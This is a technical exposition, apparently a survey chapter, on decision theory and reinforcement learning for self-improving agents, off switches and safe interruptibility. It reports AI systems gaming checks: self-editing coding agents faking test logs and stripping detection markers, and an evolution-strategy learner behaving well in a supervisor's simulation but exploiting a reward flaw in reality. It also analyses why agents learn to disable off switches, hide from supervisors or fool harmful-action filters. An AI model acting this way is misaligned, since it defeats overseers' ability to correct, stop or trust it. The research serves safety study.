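Proof runs into a difficulty when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose that a parent program reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It wants to install a successor that will take an action whenever it proves in T that the action is safe. The parent can't foresee all these proofs, so it needs a general guarantee:

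1. For every action, the parent must prove in T that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
2. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself.
3. T therefore proves that every action is safe, including actions that would destroy the program.

A system that proves this is useless as a guide to safety. If T is sound, the parent can't prove the guarantee, even though the successor uses exactly the same reasoning as the parent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. (Löb's theorem also causes trouble for programs that try to prove what would follow from their own actions.)

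The parent could use a stronger system, such as T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T. But the successor would be weaker than its parent, and could approve only successors that are weaker still. A parent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can have at most ten generations of successors.

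The parent can avoid the obstacle by checking each of the successor's decisions itself. That works for a small program with a few possible inputs, but it defeats the purpose of building a successor that can solve problems its parent can't.

Even a valid proof depends on its assumptions about the hardware and the outside world. Hibbard notes that an agent has to run on something physical, and because our knowledge of physics isn't settled, he thinks no proof can fully constrain what the agent will do. A proof about the code can therefore raise q, but not to 1.

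### Vouching for a successor by testing

An agent can instead run the new version on sample tasks before handing over control. Return to the rewrite that works with probability 0.8 and suppose that a test catches three out of four botched versions, in which case the agent keeps its old policy, worth 100. If good versions always pass, the attempt is worth

0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40) = 105

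Without the test it was worth 96. The test makes the rewrite worthwhile as long as it costs less than 5.

Several self-improving coding agents work in this way. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks instead of trying to prove that the change is beneficial, which is impossible in practice for most changes. It keeps an archive of working versions and builds new ones from them, so it can return to an older version if a line of changes turns out badly.

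Over 80 rounds of changes, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working. The same year, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues reported that another agent that edits its own code improved from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench Verified.

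The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed how such tests can fail. Some versions produced fake logs of software tests they hadn't run. The researchers then had the system try to reduce these fabrications, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. A test that the new version can influence is weak evidence about it, because the version may only be good at getting high scores.

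Even an honest test supports only limited conclusions. If a successor passes 100 independent tests, we can be fairly confident that it fails on less than about 3% of similar tasks, since a successor with a 3% failure rate would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. The tests reveal little about rare failures or unfamiliar tasks. They also wouldn't expose the successor in Tětek and colleagues' worst case, which behaves well until long after testing ends.

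A successor that can rewrite itself is harder to evaluate because its value depends on the versions that come after it. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a coding agent's own benchmark score can be a poor predictor of its descendants' performance, so they judged each version by how well its existing descendants had performed. This is closer to realistic evaluation, which accounts for what later policies will do, but it requires building and testing some descendants first.

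## Actions the agent is certain it will not take

Predicting its own choices helps a sophisticated agent plan, but an agent can know too much about itself to evaluate its options. Suppose an AI agent reads its own code and works out that it will never disable its off switch. It may still need a value for disabling the switch, for instance to check that leaving it alone is better, but conditional evaluation can't supply that value.

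The probability of an outcome O given an act A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it won't do A, the right-hand side is 0/0, which is undefined. Scoring the attempt or the command instead doesn't help, because the agent is also certain that it won't make the attempt or issue the command. This can happen even when the act is easily available and would very likely succeed.

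Soares and Fallenstein point out that this affects every option but one for a deterministic agent, one whose code and situation determine what it will do. If the agent describes itself accurately enough, it assigns probability 0 to every action except the one it will take, so it has no other action's value to compare with that one's.

An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can prove that an action has any value at all if it can prove it won't take that action, because in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent can prove it won't disable the switch, it can prove both that disabling it would be worth 9 and that disabling it would be worth −1,000. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein show how this misleads a procedure for finding a program's best action. The actions High, Med and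 Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it. If the program's code just outputs Low, it is easy to prove that the program doesn't output Med, which makes "if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3" provable too. A procedure that checks Med before High then names Med as the best action.

People can reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions. Much of the internet's encryption relies on some mathematical problems being hard. We can work out what would go wrong if they were all easy, and the answer would still make sense even if somebody proved that they aren't. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method of reasoning about such suppositions that was suitable for making decisions.

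### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of their examples is an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It decides as follows:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
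2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This looks safe, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the five. It finds a proof of this statement:

*If I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0.*

To see why a proof exists, suppose first that there is one. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0. It gets 5, so the first half of the statement is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the "if" part of the second half is false, which makes the second half true as well. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this implication.

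Löb's theorem, which also applied to programs that vouch for their successors, lets us conclude from this that a proof exists, which we normally couldn't do. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but it is a bad reason to leave the ten, because its conclusion that taking the ten leads to 0 is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Further thought can't correct the mistake, and neither can experience, because the agent never takes the ten and sees what it gets.

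A person who knows she will take the ten may also have strange ideas about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind". These ideas do no harm because she still takes the ten, whereas the formal agent's strange idea is about the ten, the better option.

The agent may take the five even if its rule doesn't treat the ten as a default and the five as the response to a proof. Suppose it instead looks for a proof of what taking each bill leads to, checking shorter proofs first, and takes the better bill. It takes the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But if we rewrite the environment's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

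Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out when this happens. The agent has to know enough about its search order to infer from the existence of a proof that it will find that proof before any other. His agent tests possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order. For the two bills, with ties going to the ten, his theorem implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the first amount it tests for the ten is below both 5 and the first amount it tests for the five. For example, an agent that tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five takes the five and loses $5, while one that tests 10 first for both takes the ten.

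Checking that a proof is valid does not protect the agent either. The blog post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from a malicious helper and acts on a valid but spurious one.

A spurious proof could lead an agent either to leave its off switch alone or to resist being shut down. It leaves the switch alone if "keep working" corresponds to the five and "disable the switch" to the ten. It resists if "resist" corresponds to the five and "let the operators shut me down" to the ten. Designers therefore can't rely on this kind of error to protect the switch.

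### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses among whole policies instead of single actions.) Before scoring anything, the agent checks for each action whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it can, it takes the action immediately. This is known as *playing chicken with the universe*.

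If the formal system proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system never proves anything false, so it never proves that the agent won't take the ten.

This also removes the spurious proof. The environment's code shows that taking the ten leads to 10. If the system could also prove that it leads to another value, such as 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it can't. So 10 is the only value it can prove for that action. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his class of agents, only search orders with the same effect guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are.

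He still finds the repair unsatisfactory, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. An agent that can edit its code might also delete the rule. For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only make the action's probability infinitely small.

The rule is also alarming when the action is disabling an off switch, because it requires the agent to disable the switch as soon as the agent proves that it never will. If the agent's formal system is sound, it will never find such a proof, but a single false assumption about its hardware could let it find one. The rule also prevents the agent from proving that it won't disable the switch, which its operators would like it to be sure of, although they may be able to prove this from outside with a stronger system.

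The blog post *Troll Bridge* describes a case in which the rule doesn't help. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as playing chicken or having an inconsistent logic. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to disaster. If it crossed anyway, it would have to be playing chicken or expecting a good outcome that contradicts its own proof, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. The agent can therefore prove that if disaster is provable, crossing leads to disaster. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to disaster, so it refuses to cross. This seems absurd, because the troll would leave the bridge alone if the agent crossed for a good reason.

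### Uncertainty and random trials

A real agent can't be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This gives every action some positive probability, so conditional evaluation always gives an answer. But the answer may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

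Rare actions also tend to have strange causes. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch would succeed nine times out of ten, so it would normally be worth 8 to the agent, against 6 for working. The agent is almost certain to keep working, and would try to disable the switch only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it does try, it is almost certainly damaged and likely to ruin its task, so conditional evaluation might value the attempt at −5. The low value comes from the damage, which choosing to make the attempt wouldn't cause. But an undamaged agent keeps working because of that low value, which is why an attempt would be such strong evidence of damage.

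A better source of uncertainty is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. If the agent attempts the action through exploration 1% of the time, and cosmic-ray damage causes an attempt one time in a million, then exploration causes 10,000 times as many attempts as damage does. The agent also observes what the action leads to.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it can assume that what it learns applies only to random trials and keep its old beliefs about deliberate actions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of its action should take a different one. This is a milder form of playing chicken, and it has the same drawback for an agent that should never touch its switch.

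A random trial may also have different consequences from a deliberate choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random event, so stealing looks profitable when the agent explores it. If stealing were part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer wouldn't hire the agent.

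### What a learner settles on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) gives a similar example with self-driving cars. If a car chose each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers couldn't tell which to expect, and careful driving would probably work better. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often. The outcome of an action then depends on the agent's policy as well as the action.

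Bell and colleagues' 2021 NeurIPS paper studies *value-based reinforcement learning*. Such an agent estimates the reward that follows each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Let V(a, π) be the true value of action a when the agent's policy is π. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest V(a, π), so the agent can't do better by switching a single action. Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy is ratifiable. With standard methods, the estimates become accurate if the agent keeps exploring every action and the environment responds smoothly to its policy.

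In one version of Newcomb's Problem, the open box contains 5, and the closed box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of taking it alone. An agent that always takes only the closed box gets 10. If it does so only 99% of the time, the closed box is worth 9.9 on average and both boxes together are worth 14.9, so the agent learns to take both. Taking both is still better when the agent does so 99% of the time, because the closed box alone is then worth 0.1 on average and both are worth 5.1. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5.

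Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable. On some views, then, the theorem doesn't show that the learner has made a mistake, but a designer who wants the highest reward can't expect this kind of learning to achieve it.

The agent may also never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts it will choose. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Death knows the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which has an expected value of 5. This is also the only ratifiable policy. Suppose the agent instead picks the city with the higher estimated value 98% of the time and the other city 2% of the time. While it mostly stays in Damascus,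 staying is worth 0.2 and fleeing is worth 9.8. Once its estimates reflect this, it mostly flees, but then Death mostly goes to Aleppo. The agent can't converge because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability.

A *softmax* agent can do better, because its probability of taking an action rises gradually with the action's estimated value. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. In experiments, a softmax agent reliably learned this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax agent almost surely never converges, because learning pushes it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

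The same thing can happen with an off switch. Suppose the operators lock the switch with probability r, the rate at which this type of agent tries to disable it. An attempt succeeds if the switch is unlocked, so with the earlier payoffs it is worth 10(1 − r) − 1 = 9 − 10r, while working is worth 6. An agent that almost never tries learns from its few random attempts that they are worth nearly 9, so it starts to try more often. The two options are equally good only when r is 0.3, so the only ratifiable policy is to try to disable the switch 30% of the time. An agent that mostly picks the action it values most can't settle at that rate, and will alternate between periods of tampering and periods of work.

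### Acts that can't be undone

An agent needs repeated trials to estimate every action accurately, but some actions allow only one. An agent that permanently disables its off switch or destroys itself can't return to the earlier situation to try the alternative or to use what it has learned.

Even a low rate of exploration makes such an act likely over time. If the agent tries it at random once in every 1,000 steps on average, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of doing so at least once within 1,000 steps. The agent then has a single observation of an act whose value may depend on rare disasters, and it has no further use for that observation. Other agents could learn from the result only if they assumed that their own switches and operators were similar.

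Not exploring the act at all creates a different problem. For agents that don't keep trying every action, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions the agent does take must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action trivially meets this condition. "Never disable the switch" could therefore be a stable result of learning as long as the agent believes that disabling it is worth less than working, even if that belief is wrong. An agent that estimates the value of disabling the switch at −1,000 when it is really 9 will leave the switch alone and never make the trial that would correct its estimate.

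Trials in a simulation avoid the damage, but an agent that recognises the simulation may treat it as a separate case, just as it would with predictable exploration. If a supervisor blocks the trial, the agent sees the effects of the block instead of the effects of the act. The agent may be able to learn how likely it is to succeed by practising harmless parts of the act, such as opening the same kind of lock elsewhere. To learn what would follow from success, it needs a model of the world that applies to acts nobody has tried.

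### Setting the act from outside

A causal model can evaluate an action the agent is certain it will not take. An intervention sets the agent's command from outside, so the calculation never divides by the probability that the agent issues it. In the five-and-ten problem, do(take the ten) leads to 10 even if the agent is certain to take the five. For the off switch, do(make the attempt) gives the usual 10q − 1, where q comes from what the agent knows about locks.

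Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has given a general method for building such a model. The model needs one variable for the agent's action, but an accurate description of a computer contains only transistors and other parts. Treating the action as a single variable can also leave out side effects of choosing it. For example, some choices may need so much computation that the machine overheats.

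They also object that interventions ignore logical connections. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An intervention changes one program's action and leaves the other's unchanged. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. But identical programs in identical situations do the same thing, so the only possible results are 2 for both and 1 for both. Many decision theorists still defend defection, because neither program's action affects the other's.

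The other player needn't be a perfect copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in this situation with its own programmers, who predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers make the same choice they predict the agent will make, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

### Choosing a policy

Soares and Fallenstein prefer to intervene on the output of the agent's algorithm, which also changes every copy and every accurate prediction of it. They also let the agent choose a whole policy before it takes its observations into account. Suppose a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that evaluates single acts pays once the virus is out, since losing $100 million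 is better than losing $150 million. An agent that evaluates policies chooses to refuse, because the blackmailer then won't release the virus and the agent will lose nothing.

The agent that refuses is certain it will never pay, so paying is another act of probability 0. If the prediction is perfect, the agent will never face the choice. To compare the two policies, it has to suppose that its algorithm gives an output it logically can't give. Soares and Fallenstein say that there is no satisfactory account of how to do this. For example, it is unclear how the agent should recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, or how changing one program's output should affect a program that merely resembles it.

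In 2025, Vanessa Kosoy proposed *disambiguative decision theory*, a formalism that needs weaker assumptions. The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the agent can leave its own policy unspecified. The agent scores each policy by its largest expected loss across these distributions, counting losses only in outcomes consistent with the policy. It then picks the policy with the lowest score.

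For the two bills, the set could contain one distribution in which the agent takes the five and gets 5, and another in which it takes the ten and gets 10. If losses are measured from 10, taking the five has a loss of 5 and taking the ten has a loss of 0, so the agent takes the ten. It never divides by the probability of an act. But its beliefs have to include a distribution in which it takes the ten, so the formalism avoids certainty about the agent's own choice and doesn't show how to reason from that certainty.

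The method can fail when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose operators give an agent a maintenance account only if they predict that it would leave its switch alone. The account raises the value of its work from 6 to 10, and using it to disable the switch would be worth 12. Leaving the switch alone is the better policy, because an agent that would disable the switch never gets the account. Relative to 12, the policy of leaving the switch alone loses 2 and the policy of disabling it loses 6. But an agent that has no account and just works is acting consistently with both policies, so the loss of 6 counts against both, and the agent is indifferent between them. If the operators sometimes grant an account by mistake, the situation does arise, and Kosoy's results imply that the agent will favour the better policy once the problem repeats enough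 times.

### Which method is at fault

Only conditional evaluation produces the undefined value and the cosmic-ray mistake. Both arise because conditional evaluation makes an act's value depend on how often, and why, the agent does it. Intervening on the command removes that dependence.

The spurious proof is harder to classify. The agent needs to determine what would happen if it took the ten, which is a counterfactual question, but it uses logical implication, which holds nothing fixed. An intervention would preserve the environment's rule that taking the ten yields 10. The error is therefore using logical implication in place of counterfactual evaluation.

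Reinforcement learning is also easy to mistake for conditional evaluation, because each of its estimates is an average of the rewards that followed an action. But random trials break the link between the action and whatever predicted it, so in Newcomb's Problem the learner makes the same choice as counterfactual evaluation and gets 5 instead of 10. If this is a failure, it comes from evaluating single acts counterfactually, which also leads copies of an agent to defect against each other. Evaluating policies avoids both results, but it requires suppositions that nobody yet knows how to interpret in general.

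An agent whose operators don't respond to its policy can do without those suppositions. It can intervene on the command, and it gets a definite value for disabling its switch even if it is certain that it never will. When the operators do respond, it should compare policies, but this doesn't guarantee that it will leave the switch alone. In the example where they lock the switch with probability r, a policy of trying at rate r is worth

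6(1 − r) + r(9 − 10r) = 6 + 3r − 10r²

This is highest when r is 0.15. An agent that chooses the best policy still goes for the switch about one time in seven, half as often as an agent following the ratifiable policy.

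## Learning agents whose actions are overridden

Instead of locking the off switch, operators can override the agent's actions while it works. If the agent is still learning, these overrides become part of its experience, and it may learn to avoid them.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, called a state, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. If the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by γ for every step of delay. Value-based learners often keep a table of values Q(s, a), each the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s.

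### Interrupting a warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets 0. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore only 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside and sort, even though the human only meant to keep it dry. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience is also likely to bias what it learns.

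Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make an interruption a temporary change in the agent's own policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy and π_INT is the one the operators impose, such as "stop moving". I(s) is the chance that an interruption is called for in state s, and θ limits how often interruptions go through. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't prevent it from learning the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

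Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. After taking action a in state s, it receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

- *Q-learning:* r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), using the highest estimate for any action a′ in the new state
- *Sarsa:* r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If an operator interrupts the agent in s′, Sarsa uses the operator's action as a′. If that action has a low value, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led to s′, so the agent learns to avoid s′. Q-learning uses the best action in s′ even if the operator chooses a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't.

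In their counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 a step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total. It can also earn 1 a step by entering a state where operators may interrupt it and cut its reward to 0. Entering that state is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions go through at least half the time, so an agent using Sarsa learns to stay put. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if a′, the next action used in its update, comes from the agent's own policy instead of the interrupted behaviour.

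If operators always interrupt the agent in some state, it never finds out what its other actions do there. The proof therefore requires θ to approach 1 slowly, for example as 1 − c/ln t at step t, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 1, pressing the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, which is a serious drawback in an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

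Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, also call this slow schedule a limitation. They propose moving an interrupted agent into a simulation in which it seems to keep working and earning rewards. This works only while the agent can't tell the simulation from the real task.

Some interruptions should affect what the agent does. If operators shut a robot down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again won't prepare. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

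### When the executed action differs from the selected one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent selects a. The function can represent a supervisor, a worn motor, or errors from compressing a policy to fit smaller hardware.

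The override can depend on the agent's whole policy, not just on the action it selects now. For example, a supervisor might simulate the agent in other situations before letting it act, or inspect the activity inside its neural network.

An agent can avoid overrides by changing its situation, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also shape its policy to avoid triggering the override, perhaps by making its network look harmless to an inspector. They call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial policy incentive*. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter meant to block its harmful actions.

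### Four objectives

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several objectives for a learning agent lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt show that this no longer holds when the executed action can differ from the one the agent selected.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where R_t is the reward at step t:

π = argmax E[Σ γ^t R_t | π]

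Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more reward. The rewards reflect every override, so the agent can learn both to change its situation and to shape its policy.

*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. The update after each step is

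Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] / N(s, a)

where a is the *executed* action and N(s, a) counts how often the agent has executed it in s. If the agent selects "left" and a supervisor makes it go up, it updates its estimate for "up". It therefore doesn't credit its own choice with the results of the substitute.

*Virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with an action from the agent's own policy:

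Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

Langlois and Everitt call this repaired version of Sarsa "virtual Sarsa." It also leads to the best policy for a world without overrides.

*Empirical policy value* uses the same equation but draws a′ from P_A(π, s′), as ordinary Sarsa does, so its estimates account for later overrides. But the agent still picks the action with the highest estimate, ignoring the possibility that this action will be overridden.

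| Objective | Counts an override now | Counts later overrides | Reason to change its situation | Reason to shape its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | No | No | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | No | No | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the off-switch example, suppose a shutdown counts as an override that replaces the agent's work with idling. A reward maximiser then calculates a value of 6 for working and 10q − 1 for trying to disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa learns the same values, as long as nobody overrides the attempt itself. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave the shutdown out of their values, both during normal work and after a failed attempt. Working is therefore worth 10 and the attempt 10 − 1 = 9, whatever q is, so the agent keeps working.

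Q-learning thus builds in a form of Pollock's action omnipotence, because it values actions as if the agent's selections were always executed. An agent that assumes success only in disabling the switch tries to disable it. If the agent also assumes success in its ordinary work, it expects to finish anyway and gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, so a better lockpick wouldn't change its choice. But the agent is only indifferent to shutdown, so it would still disable the switch if doing so saved it a step.

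Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa reach these solutions if the agent keeps a table of estimates and executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa's random exploration must also fade out. Exploration doesn't guarantee that the agent executes every action often enough, since an override can block an action every time the agent selects it.

Ordinary Sarsa may have no solution to reach. In one example, with γ = 0.9, action A is worth 2 and action B is worth −2. Action C gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the agent is certain to choose C, the override turns C into B. If the agent is less than certain to choose C, C is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose it. Once the agent always chooses C, C is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should choose A instead.

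### A supervisor that runs a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on a task with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other setting. In either setting it can complete the job, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. Completing the job gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3, and aborting gives −3.

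When the agent enters the real job, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort. Each learner trained for 10 million steps and ended with the same policy in all 100 runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of getting the other setting.

| Learner | Setting chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
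|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the job would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with this policy because of how they broke ties, then moved to policies that received less reward. Exploration sometimes made the simulated agent behave well, so the supervisor occasionally let a real exploit through, and the agents learned that it gave a reward of 3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept choosing the exploit even though the supervisor nearly always stopped them. Ordinary Sarsa accounted for the supervisor's interventions and stayed in the simulation.

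The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation but to exploit the flaw in the reward when acting in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates under test so that it can misbehave when more is at stake. They suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

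This is a good argument while somebody is watching and can fix the reward. But the Q-learning agent has learned to exploit the real job, and would succeed as soon as the supervisor left. Ignoring overrides keeps an agent from working around its supervisor, but also from learning what the supervisor objects to.

Agents that take overrides into account have a different problem when supervision ends. Suppose a supervisor keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but not afterwards. A car that learned to rely on the corrections may then drive off the road.

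### The switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, which makes the route longer.

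In the other environment, a flask of whisky lies between the agent and gold that gives a reward of 50. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5, but random actions then replace the agent's choices 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt made this grid smaller and biased the random actions away from the gold, because unbiased ones would reduce the agent's reward only a little in such a small grid.

| Learner | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
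|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each learner got one environment right and the other wrong. The plots show 15 training runs per learner, though an appendix gives the number as 10. Virtual Sarsa's result for the switch is the least reliable, because individual runs fluctuated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think their fixed learning rate probably caused the fluctuation.

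The interruption and the whisky both replace the agent's chosen actions. An agent that ignores such replacements in its estimates has no reason to disable the switch, but also none to avoid the whisky. Suppose the gold is 5 steps away through the whisky and 7 steps away around it, and a drunk agent needs 40 steps on average. Drinking is worth 5 + 50 − 40 = 15, and going around is worth 50 − 7 = 43. But Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 50 − 5 = 50, as if the agent could still walk straight afterward.

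Leike and colleagues had found a similar pattern in agents that use neural networks instead of tables. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions but drank the whisky. It avoided the whisky when it used Sarsa's update instead of Q-learning's. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button.

They attributed the pattern to the difference between *on-policy* methods such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The pattern depends instead on whether the update uses the next action the agent selected or the one it executed.

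Small changes to an algorithm can therefore affect safety. Rainbow normally updates its estimates using the rewards from several steps the agent actually took. Leike and colleagues had to turn this feature off because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The feature makes later overrides affect the agent's estimates, so it could presumably also give the agent a reason to press the button.

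### Choosing which action to record

A designer can avoid the trade-off by having the agent record the executed action when it is interrupted, but the action it selected when it is drunk. If a drunk agent selects "right" and stumbles left, it then updates its estimate for "right" and learns that this choice no longer reliably takes it right. The whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would then avoid the whisky.

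The designer can have the agent record either the actions that are executed or the actions it selects. If it records executed actions, it learns what those actions lead to, but not the risk that it won't perform them. Recording selected actions includes that risk, because the agent learns what follows from selecting an action, whether or not the action is carried out.

A learning agent can lose a safety property if it records the action it selected instead of the one that was executed. In Leike and colleagues' grid, an interruption could make the environment execute "up" when Rainbow had selected "left". Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow updated on "up". If it had updated on "left", it would have learned that going left from that cell often leaves it stuck, which would have given it a reason to press the button.

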